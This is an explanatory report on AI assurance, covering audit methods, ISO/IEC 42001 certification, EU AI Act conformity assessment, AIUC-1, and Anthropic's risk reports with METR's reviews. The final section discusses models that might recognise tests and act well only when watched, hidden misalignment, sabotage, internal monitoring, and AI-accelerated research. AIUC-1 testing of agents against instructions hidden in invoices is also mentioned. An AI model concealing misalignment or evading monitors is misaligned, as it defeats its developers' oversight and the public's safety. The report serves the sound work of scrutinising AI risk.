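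The team took the distinction from business accounting, citing an accountant's blog post, but the profession's own standards use the words differently. The full title of the IAASB's international standard *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) includes "Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews", which implies that an audit is one kind of assurance. Kim and colleagues also count audits as part of assurance, so their usage partly agrees with the standard's.

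Many writers on AI use "audit" for both activities. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) separates technology-oriented audits from process-oriented ones. In a technology audit, an auditor gives a system inputs and studies its outputs, often without needing the company's permission. In one such audit, Buolamwini and Gebru found that systems for classifying faces by gender were much more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. A process audit examines how a company trains its staff, assembles its data and checks its systems. Auditors need the company's cooperation for this, but they can trace a fault to its source, such as a training set with too few darker-skinned faces.

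Mökander found that the two groups of researchers rarely talked to each other and argued that a workable audit needs both approaches. Kim and colleagues call that combination assurance. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adopts Mökander's broader sense of "audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, likewise defines an audit as covering an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. A buyer told that a system "has been audited" therefore still has to ask whether anyone tested it.

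### How a review works

The method has five steps:

1. The assessors name the people who hold each of six roles. Leaders set the goals, designers turn a business need into a technical problem, developers build the model, and deployers fit it into the organisation's work. The other two roles are the end-users and the people the system affects, or their representatives. One person can hold several roles.
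2. They interview these people about each stage of the project, from the original reason for building the system to its monitoring in use. A chart of responsibilities shows which stages to press each person on. For example, the assessors can ask leaders what alternatives without AI they considered, and what would make them shut the system down.
3. They collect the data, source code, models and documents.
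4. They score the system on a maturity matrix.
5. They turn the scores into a grade and write a report. For each low score, the report recommends the steps needed to reach the next level.

The assessors are supposed to be third parties, which Kim and colleagues define as people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A colleague from another department would meet this definition but not the ISO/IEC one, which requires independence from the whole provider. DSSG's *assurance report template*, which accompanies the method, also requires the assessors to be independent of the organisation.

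A maturity matrix describes what poor, adequate and good practice look like in each area of work, and the assessor picks the description that fits. Organisations already use such models to assess themselves. *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023) sets out Microsoft's version, which has 24 dimensions based on interviews and focus groups with over 90 people. The model from MITRE, an American research organisation, has 20 dimensions and five levels, from "Initial" to "Optimized".

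The CMMI Institute launched another AI maturity model in July 2026, aimed at governance, risk, compliance and security teams (Salivio, 2026, *CMMI launches AI maturity model for governance teams*). According to IT Brief UK, IBM Consulting sponsored the working group that developed its AI content and was also one of the firms evaluated in the pilot.

Those models describe an organisation, whereas the Carnegie Mellon matrix describes a single system. It has 41 subcategories, and the assessors score each one twice, once for process and once for outcome. The interviews supply the process scores, and the collected data, code and documents supply the outcome scores. This is the subcategory called "organizational feasibility", slightly condensed:

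| Level | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lagging | The team has not considered how people do the task today or how the AI system would fit into existing work. | The existing way of working is better in every relevant respect. |
| 2. Basic | The team has considered how people do the task today and partly understands best practice or the business model. It may still need agreement on how the system will fit in. | The system matches some best practices and partly fits the business model. It forces major changes to people's work and does not fit in well with them. |
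| 3. Intermediate | The team has agreement on how the system will fit existing processes or change them. It could still learn more, for example by asking more people. | The system matches most best practices. It forces major changes, but overall it still fits the business model. |
| 4. Industry-Leading | The team has that agreement, and the description mentions no remaining gaps. | The system matches existing best practices and fits the business model. |

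The descriptions leave a lot to the assessor's judgement. Almost any team could learn more by asking more people, so levels 3 and 4 in the process column are hard to tell apart. In the subcategory on risks, level 3 requires the team to have considered all the likely and serious ones, while level 4 requires "a sufficient number" of the potential risks, with no figure given. Kim and colleagues do not report whether two assessors working separately would give the same scores.

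The outcome column for stakeholder engagement also contains an error. At the first stage of a project, the description of the best level says that all of the stakeholders' input "has not been incorporated". An experienced assessor would see what the team meant, but the mistake is awkward in a rubric intended to reduce ambiguity.

### The four grades

The assessors grade five stages: the system's purpose, data, modelling, testing, and deployment with monitoring. The system's overall grade is the lowest of the five.

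| Grade | What it means | When a stage receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assessors did not have enough access. | They could not give at least one score. |
| 2 | The system falls short of baseline expectations. | At least one score is Lagging. |
| 3 | The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice. | The lowest score is Basic. |
| 4 | The system meets best practice. | Every score is Intermediate or better. |

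Using the lowest score prevents a strength in one area from hiding a weakness in another. SMIRK's overall miss rate, for example, hid the poor results for the construction worker. The rule also gives a firm the worst grade, a 1, for refusing to show its test results, and a 2 for showing bad ones.

The rule is harsh, though, because the 41 subcategories produce 82 scores. If each score independently had a 1% chance of being Lagging, the chance that none was Lagging would be 0.99⁸², or about 44%, so more than half of such systems would get a 2 at best. Real scores are probably correlated, which would make the result less severe.

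Every subcategory also has equal weight. A team with no way to turn off a harmful model gets a 2, and so does a team that has never considered how much of its code and data to publish and whose organisation has no policy on this. These failings differ greatly in importance, but a reader who sees only the overall grade can't tell them apart. The rules also do not explain how to grade a system that has not yet been deployed, even though Kim and colleagues want reviews throughout a project.

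A grade of 4 means that the system meets best practice as Kim and colleagues define it, based on earlier research and their own experience of building AI systems. It does not mean that the system is safe. The method combines process and outcome evidence but has no assurance case, so nobody has to write down an argument for why good scores would show that, for instance, the housing tool treats applicants fairly.

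### What the interviews found

For the document-tagging tool, the researchers interviewed four employees: a designer, two developers (one of whom also worked on deployment) and a leader. The firm had already decommissioned the tool. The leader said it came from the business's eagerness to "show that they're doing something in the AI domain", and there was little evidence at the time that it was technically feasible. The team had not consulted the intended users properly and was, in the designer's words, "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was received poorly in testing, and the firm never deployed it.

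A test of the model could have measured how many documents it tagged correctly and might have revealed the modelling difficulties that the leader was later brought in to address. But it could not have shown that the staff had no use for the tags, however accurate.

The housing tool was still in testing. The researchers interviewed seven people: three who had each worked on its design, development and deployment, one leader, and three end-users. One end-user wanted concrete information about the model's downstream effects but had no way to get it. A test on past cases would not have provided this information, because it can measure how well a model predicts but not what happens to people once staff act on its predictions.

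Both projects had also lost knowledge as people left. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and one end-user said that the early stages now felt "a little messy" in their mind. Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation that can afford only one review should do it early, when people still remember their decisions and problems are cheaper to fix. An early review of the tagging tool might have saved the cost of building it.

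### What the experts doubted

The researchers also interviewed a data scientist and a director, both experts in auditing and governance from large financial services companies. Each interview lasted 90 minutes and included a ten-minute presentation of the method. Both experts liked the method and thought professionals could learn it easily. When asked about similar methods, they could name only internal ones.

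Their doubts were fairly mild. The data scientist thought the definitions of designers and deployers might be too broad for some organisations. The director pointed out that real projects go back and forth between stages, and that the matrix would need a plan for keeping up with changes in AI development. Participants also worried about the time and money reviews take. They suggested concentrating on high-risk systems, asking people fewer questions about stages they hardly knew, and replacing some interviews with emails.

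The most serious doubt came from an end-user of the housing tool, who struggled with the questions, was unsure whether their answers had helped, and thought that people in need of housing might not understand the questions "at all". This is a large problem because the method gives those people a role of their own and they have the most at stake. In response, the researchers say that assessors need training in how to rephrase questions.

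### How much the trials show

The trials provide some evidence that interviews can uncover problems a model test would miss, but much less evidence for the matrix and the grades.

The first trial was partly circular, because the researchers used what they learned from the tagging tool's staff to design the matrix and then applied it to the same tool. The matrix unsurprisingly picked up the firm's weaknesses. The staff also knew that the project had failed, and a failure is easier to explain afterwards than to predict. The housing tool was the fairer test, but the problems the researchers reported from it are less striking.

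The method's main selling point is that it examines process and outcome together, but both trials tested only process. Kim and colleagues say that they did not collect the data, performance results or documents for either tool, and that outsiders often struggle to get such material. Without it, they had no proper basis for the outcome scores. They report no overall grade for either tool, but under their own rules both should have received a 1 for inadequate access.

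The researchers also interviewed no one whom the housing tool might affect and none of the tagging tool's intended users. The finding that the firm had neglected those users therefore came from the people responsible. That makes it more believable, if anything, but the users might have had other complaints.

The researchers designed the method, carried out the reviews and judged the results themselves. They had no comparison group and did not check later whether either organisation had improved anything. They acknowledge this and say a true test would be a randomised study over several years, with repeated reviews and a comparison with other approaches. They also cite a survey in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective, so even this small study gives their method more evidence than most such tools have. They call the method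 "effective at diagnosing issues" because it found problems like those in earlier research, but eleven well-chosen interviews might have found the same problems without a matrix.

### The ethics audit at AstraZeneca

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022), an earlier study, followed a much larger process audit. For 12 months, Mökander and Floridi observed the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through an audit against its own ethics principles. They sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. Unlike the Carnegie Mellon team, they were not testing their own method, because an outside professional services firm carried out the audit. However, they disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship.

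The auditors examined the company's overall AI governance and then looked in depth at selected projects. This took 14 weeks and around 2,000 person-hours. By comparison, the 11 interviews in the Carnegie Mellon trials took 11 to 22 hours in total, but that excludes preparation and analysis, and the trials covered only two tools.

Even with that much effort, the auditors depended on the business to pick projects for review, and any business would be tempted to pick its better ones. AstraZeneca had no full inventory of its AI systems for the auditors to choose from, partly because its staff disagreed about what counted as AI. One manager insisted that their team did only "large scale analytics". Neither the auditors nor AstraZeneca could fully see the training data for systems bought from suppliers.

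The prospect of the audit led managers to discuss the ethics principles with their teams and encouraged parts of the business to set up ways of following them. One employee worried that preparing for the audit was becoming the goal. The study shows that an audit can change what managers do, but Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any AI system became better or safer, so it does not show that patients benefited.

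The auditors ran no technical tests and did not review code, data sets or model outputs in detail. Some employees found this odd, and one said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because it requires less access to confidential material and can improve future systems as well as current ones. But they accept that an audit with no technical element cannot verify what effects a self-learning system will have over time. Kim and colleagues designed their method to address this limitation, but their trials had the same limitation because they lacked data and test results.

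## ISO/IEC 42001 and other certificates

Few buyers of AI could arrange a review like the ones at AstraZeneca and Carnegie Mellon, so they are more likely to see a certificate. The main international one for AI certifies that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. IEC (2023), one of its two publishers, calls it the world's first standard for AI management systems.

A management system is an organisation's documented policies, roles and routines for controlling a particular kind of risk. To certify a company, an independent body checks that system against the standard. The certificate is therefore evidence about how the company works. The certifier does not have to test the company's products, and the standard sets no limit on how often a product may fail.

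### What the standard requires

The requirements run from clause 4 to clause 10, as in ISO's other management standards (Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements* summarises them in plain language). If the triage tool's vendor wanted a certificate, its work might look like this:

| Clause | What the vendor has to do | A record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which products and activities the management system covers. | A scope statement that names the triage tool |
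| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. | A policy from senior managers and a named person in charge of the tool |
| 6. Planning | Assess the risks and the effects on people, then choose controls. | An impact assessment that lists missed emergencies |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and proper documents. | Training records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and reassess the risks after significant changes. | A risk assessment dated before the March update |
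| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit its own work and have senior managers review the system. | Minutes of a meeting that discussed missed patients |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes. | A report on one missed patient, with the cause and the fix |

The planning clause separates risk assessment from impact assessment. The risk assessment covers what could go wrong, how likely it is and how serious it would be. The impact assessment focuses on what the system could do to people. iTeh's *Information technology*, a standards seller's summary, lists safety and fairness among the subjects of the impact assessment.

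The standard also lists sources of risk for companies to check. The table of contents of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) shows seven, including the complexity of the environment, the level of automation and hardware problems. Such a list helps somewhat with Leveson's problem of the hazard that nobody thought of, but "complexity of environment" is so general that it probably wouldn't make anyone think of, for example, a hospital's intake form.

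A company starts from an annex of 38 controls in nine groups, covering areas such as data, the system's life cycle and relations with other companies (*ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, an unofficial summary). It then records the controls it has chosen, and its reasons for leaving any out, in a "statement of applicability". This flexibility is sensible, since a firm that buys a finished model has little use for controls on training data. But two certified companies may have done quite different work, and a buyer cannot tell without reading the statement and the scope.

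### The audit, and who checks the auditors

The certifier's auditors first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready, then check whether staff do what the documents describe. A certificate lasts three years, and the auditors return every year for a surveillance visit.

Auditors cannot read everything, so they take samples. Suppose the triage vendor handled one in 20 of its incident reports badly. An auditor who picked 20 reports at random would have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing none of the badly handled ones.

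A company can buy a certificate from almost anyone, so the certifier's standing matters. Accreditation bodies check certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ANAB, which does this in the United States, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. Schellman, a competitor of Sensiba, says it was the first to receive one.

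ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements for certifiers. IEC (2025) says they help certifiers to demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability, and ISO says that auditors of AI management systems need specialised knowledge. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) gives the newness of the market as the reason for setting competence criteria. ANAB had been accrediting certifiers for about ten months before the final version of these requirements existed. Sensiba, for example, received its accreditation in May 2025, two months before publication. That does not make the early certificates bad, and because certificates are limited to three years, the first of them come up for renewal from late 2027.

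The shortage of proven assessors extends well beyond this standard. The UK government's roadmap, which described the quality of British assurance services as unclear, put the market's value at £1.01 billion in 2024. It projected that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI were reduced, which implies growth of about 30% a year. If the number of assessors grew at the same rate, more than half would have been in the job for less than three years, even if nobody left.

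The other problem the roadmap raises, that clients withhold information from assessors, applies less to management records, because a client must produce them to get a certificate. The exception is a supplier's model, whose training data may be closed to both client and auditor, as at AstraZeneca.

In the roadmap, published in September 2025, Keir Starmer's government promised to support third-party assessors and considered ways to raise the quality of their work. That government left office in 2026.

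### A certified vendor with a failing product

Suppose the triage vendor passes its audit in February. In March, a hospital redesigns its intake form, and the box for patients receiving oxygen moves to a field that the tool does not read. A patient whose blood oxygen is normal only because of a mask now looks well. The tool used to miss one emergency in 2,000, and now it misses one in 100. If the hospital sees 5,000 patients a year who need immediate care, the tool now sends about one of them to the waiting room every week, up from about one every five months.

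The certificate stays valid, and nothing in it is false. The next surveillance visit is 11 months away, and by then the tool would have missed around 45 patients.

Clause 9 should lead the vendor to notice the fault much sooner. It requires a company to decide what to measure, how and when, and to evaluate the results. If the vendor follows up the patients its tool marked "can wait" and counts those who turned out to need immediate care, it will find about four in the first month, more than it would normally expect in a year. Clause 10 would then require it to correct the fault, look for the cause and check that the correction worked.

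However, the vendor chooses the measure. It might track only complaints and downtime, and ward staff might not connect a patient's collapse with a form. The internal audit would confirm that somebody counted the complaints every month, as the procedure required, managers would review a reassuring number, and the records for clause 9 would be in order. A good external auditor would ask why the vendor does not measure the harm at the top of its own impact assessment, but a less experienced one could easily accept the file.

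Reassessing the risks under Clause 8 could have caught the problem even earlier, because a new form is a reason to reassess. But somebody at the hospital would have had to think of telling the vendor about the form.

### The European Union's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act covers the product as well as the company. Its strictest rules, short of a ban, apply to "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The company that puts such a system on the market, called the provider, must have a quality management system and keep technical documentation on each product, including its test results. A conformity assessment must then show that the requirements are met.

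The use of the system largely determines who carries out the assessment. Sometimes it has to be a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the purpose. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the routes:

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice | The provider |
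| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum services or an EU institution |
| Products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

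These routes come from the article's original text. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, changed parts of the article, so a provider should check the amended version. *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, an independent guide, describes broadly the same routes.

A company that sells software for screening job applicants can therefore assess it without an outside assessor. Under this procedure, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces, the provider checks its own quality system, examines its documentation, and confirms that it developed the system as the documentation describes. In ISO/IEC's terms this is a first-party assessment, although the provider is legally responsible for the result.

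A notified body does considerably more than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the quality system and the technical documentation, then keeps the quality system under surveillance. It can ask for the training and test data, and it runs its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. This is fairly close to integrated assurance. The Act does not require an assurance case, but the documentation must explain some of the choices that an assurance case would cover.

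The triage tool could get a thorough outside examination or none at all, depending on how the law classifies it. The Act lists emergency triage of patients under essential services, which points to self-assessment. But software that guides medical decisions often also counts as a medical device, and device law may then require assessment by a notified body.

The Commission can move self-assessed uses to the notified-body route. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

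A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which partly addresses the problem of test results that no longer match the product. Changes to a system that continues to learn are exempt if the provider described them in advance. The hospital's new intake form would probably not count as a modification, because nobody altered the tool.

### Late standards

As of December 2026, none of these high-risk rules applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for listed uses, such as employment and biometrics, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products by 12 months to 2 August 2028 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*).

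According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), one reason for the delay is that harmonised standards were late. These standards turn the Act's legal requirements into technical specifications. A provider that follows one listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for the standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and then an extended one in August.

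The first one, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and covers quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". The standard took legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). A week later, the European Parliament's researchers reported that all the others were still in development. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists risk management, data quality and human oversight among the topics they will cover.

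A provider can therefore use a harmonised standard to show that its company is properly organised, but not to show that its product is accurate enough, because no harmonised standard covers accuracy. ISO/IEC 42001 does not fill this gap, because it is not a harmonised standard and a certificate gives no legal presumption of conformity. The gap matters most for biometrics. If the rules applied today, a provider of face recognition would need a notified body to assess its system, because the standards that would let it assess itself do not exist.

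The way these standards are made has also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make their development more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). By October, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It instead points companies to a code of practice, which does not carry the presumption of conformity.

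### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, systems that not only produce text but also take actions, such as editing records or sending messages. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it includes tests of the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls, on subjects from security and reliability to effects on society.

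The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that lists certificate holders in its registry. The client first chooses which agents to submit. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the client's policies, safeguards and tests, and help to close them. AIUC then tests the agent, while an AIUC-approved audit firm collects the other evidence and writes the report. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every quarter.

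Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit and advisory firms and holds the certificate, says that the tests involve thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. The 3/n rule does not apply to these scenarios because somebody selected them rather than sampling them at random. A buyer would also need to know how many scenarios the agent failed.

Quarterly testing suits fast-changing software much better than an annual visit does. Problems can still arise between tests, since a company that updates its agent every week would release about 13 versions each quarter.

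Many business customers already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses the supplier's controls over areas such as security and privacy. A "Type 2" report covers how those controls worked over a period of months. Some audit firms now offer both SOC 2 examinations and AIUC-1 audits, including Sensiba, which has provisional approval for AIUC-1. Fieldguide holds a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as well as AIUC-1.

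SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 together cover a wide range of issues. For an agent that reads clients' accounts, SOC 2 could show who can open the files, ISO/IEC 42001 could show who at the company is responsible for the agent, and AIUC-1 could show how the agent responds to an instruction hidden in an invoice. However, each document has its own scope, and a company can hold all three without anyone having checked that they cover the same version of the same agent. The buyer has to check this and work out what the three together prove.

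Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. He adds that some controls on safety and society require only documents. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser tells buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and to find out which model versions and tools the audit covered.

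His main worry is AIUC's combination of roles. AIUC writes the rules, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. It also helps clients prepare for certification. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers from advising clients on the management systems they certify, because they would be judging their own advice. No outside accreditation body holds AIUC to a similar rule.

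AIUC's founders reply that AIUC insures the agents it certifies, so it would lose money if they caused damage. That gives it a stake that an ordinary certifier lacks, but an insurer pays only for the losses its policies cover. If an agent harms somebody in a way the policy excludes, or its owner never bought the insurance, AIUC loses little except reputation.

### What a certificate is worth

Companies that sell AI certification mostly promote it as a source of trust. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, calls AIUC-1 "the reference standard for AI agents". AIUC's standards lead, Emil Bender Lassen, says that AIUC-1's inclusion in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry gives customers and regulators greater confidence (Cloud Security Alliance). Neither statement is about how often certified products fail.

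There is still a reasonable case for certificates. A hospital choosing between 20 vendors will not read 20 safety cases, but a common set of requirements at least lets it discard the vendors with no management system. Auditors also come back. While the Nimrod safety case was being finished, the same duct ruptured on another Nimrod, and an outsider who returned every year might have asked what anyone had done about it. A certified company also has to put someone in charge of each part of the work, which makes people less likely to assume that a hazard is someone else's job.

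The most common objection is that companies produce paperwork and call it safety. In a sponsored post for ISACA, a professional association, the training company QA warns that badly applied standards become "compliance relics". QA has services to promote, but Haddon-Cave and an AstraZeneca employee had much the same worry.

The other objection is that clients choose and pay their assessors. A certifier that fails too many companies may lose business to an easier one. Zeltser says that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. He also compares AIUC's position to that of the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Accreditation offers some protection, because a certifier that passes everyone risks losing it. But the accreditation body sees only a fraction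 of the audits, so a lenient certifier could go unnoticed for some time.

This evidence consists of opinions and comparisons with other industries. Comparing failures at certified and uncertified companies would give better evidence, but even that would be hard to interpret, because careful companies are probably more likely to seek a certificate. A hospital that receives a certificate from the triage vendor can reasonably conclude that the vendor has routines for finding mistakes. To learn whether those routines work, the hospital should ask for the latest count of missed patients and how the vendor counted them.

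## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

The triage vendor's certificate shows a hospital that an auditor checked the vendor's routines, but does not explain why the tool should be considered safe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its reasoning about the most serious risks from its systems, and outside reviewers have publicly criticised that reasoning.

Anthropic published its first risk report in October 2025 as practice for duties it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act against its intentions in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk very low, "but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with two reviews,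 one by its own staff and one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR explained in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that it had seen unredacted drafts.

The first regular Risk Report came out in February 2026 and the second in August.

### What the policy covers

The policy sets thresholds for two dangerous capabilities: automating AI research and developing new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic writes the policy and can change it. It updated both thresholds between February and August, and the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) also lists changes to the rules on how recent a report's information must be, what the company may redact, and who reviews the report. A reader who compares the February and August reports therefore has to check for changes in the standard as well as in the models.

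Under these rules, a report covers events up to a month before publication, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The August report therefore stops at 15 July. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board, may request an outside review but had not done so. Mowshowitz thought it should at least request one next time.

For each threat in a report, Anthropic says which models matter, what they can do, how they behave and what safeguards are in place, then gives an overall level of risk. In February it also assessed what the risk would be if every AI developer had similar models and practices. This is useful because a company could otherwise call its own risk small by pointing to competitors.

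The August report is 186 pages long. Two of its four ratings rose, though neither went above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers. The risk from misaligned models, which behave in ways their developer did not intend, rose from "very low" to "low", though Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

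The other change corrected a mistake. Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had not noticed a gap in a safeguard against misuse for known types of chemical and biological weapon, and it revised the rating retroactively. The Nimrod safety case contained a worse error of the same type, because it relied on a fire suppression system that did not exist. METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on these weapons.

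### The argument about misalignment

The misalignment section comes closest to an assurance case. The table condenses Anthropic's eight main claims into six steps, and the right-hand column gives the kind of support each step seems to need most.

| Step | Claim | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models probably cannot do serious harm without anyone noticing. | Tests |
| 2 | The bad behaviour that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm. | Tests and monitoring |
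| 3 | It is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has missed. | Tests, experience with earlier models, and judgement about the training |
| 4 | Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations would do little harm on average. | Tests and judgement |
| 5 | If a model does misbehave, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. | Monitoring and company practice |
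| 6 | Anthropic has considered the right threats, and the risk that somebody misaligned a model on purpose is low. | Judgement and company practice |

The safeguards in step 5 include monitoring what models do inside the company, limiting what they can access, and reviewing changes to code. Anthropic says these are "likely" to prevent catastrophe if the misalignment is of a known kind or appears only in some situations, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if it is hidden and affects everything the model does. The case against catastrophe from this most dangerous kind of misalignment therefore depends mainly on step 3.

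Anthropic supports step 3 with four arguments. Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely. Experience with deliberately adversarial training and a review of how the company trained the current models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". An alignment assessment, in which staff examine a model's behaviour, suggests that it is "unlikely". Anthropic concludes from these four moderate statements that the danger is "very unlikely".

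That reasoning is legitimate if the arguments are fairly independent. Suppose, for illustration, that experience with earlier models puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 10%, and that each of the other three arguments cuts the odds by a factor of three. If they are independent, the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:243, a chance of about 0.4%. If all three share a weakness and together cut the odds by only a factor of three, the chance is still about 3.6%.

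One possible shared weakness is that a model that recognises tests could look well behaved in the alignment assessment, and its predecessors could have looked well behaved for the same reason. Anthropic lists this among the section's limitations, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow. These limitations are much like the defeaters in an assurance case.

The section also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review may contain good points, but it is hard to count as independent evidence of whether Claude can be trusted.

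### What METR saw and concluded

METR published two reviews of the August report. The first, on misalignment, is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but did neither. METR made small changes after feedback from the company but kept all its conclusions.

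Reviewers in this position can find a gap in the reasoning, but they cannot find a monitoring failure that the authors left out or did not know about.

METR had much more information for its second review, which covered automated research. The worry is that AI could speed up the development of better AI until safeguards cannot keep pace. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its production systems. It said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)). Its best tests of this ability had saturated, meaning the models scored too close to the top for the results to be very informative.

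METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is significant because an early warning is meant to leave time to prepare while the risk is still low.

The reviewers had read a private version of the report along with extensive internal data, which they also used for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public cannot see it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

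METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. It could also say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These are good terms for a confidential review, but readers have to take METR's word for what the evidence shows. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have read it differently, so publishing it would have been especially useful.

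Redaction was a smaller issue when METR had access to less material. In March, for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted report with only five passages that the public version lacked. Deeper access gives reviewers better evidence, but more of that evidence is likely to be secret.

### Whether Anthropic met earlier objections

METR had been more critical of the equivalent section in February's report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic argued there that because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of its entry-level researchers, the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Most of Anthropic's tests had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

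The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, every one of them would have ticked that box.
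- Five employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It did not follow up in the same way with people whose answers implied low risk, so a mistake in that direction would have survived.
- One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".
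- The survey's title and wording told employees that its purpose was to rule the capability in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Its experience running controlled trials with software developers also made it sceptical that people can judge AI's effect on their own work.

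METR's other main objection was to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had tried to rule out only the full automation of AI research, but progress could also become dangerously fast if AI did all the coding and ran all the experiments while humans still chose the direction of research. METR also wanted Anthropic to justify treating AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, such as biology.

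METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the public having used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

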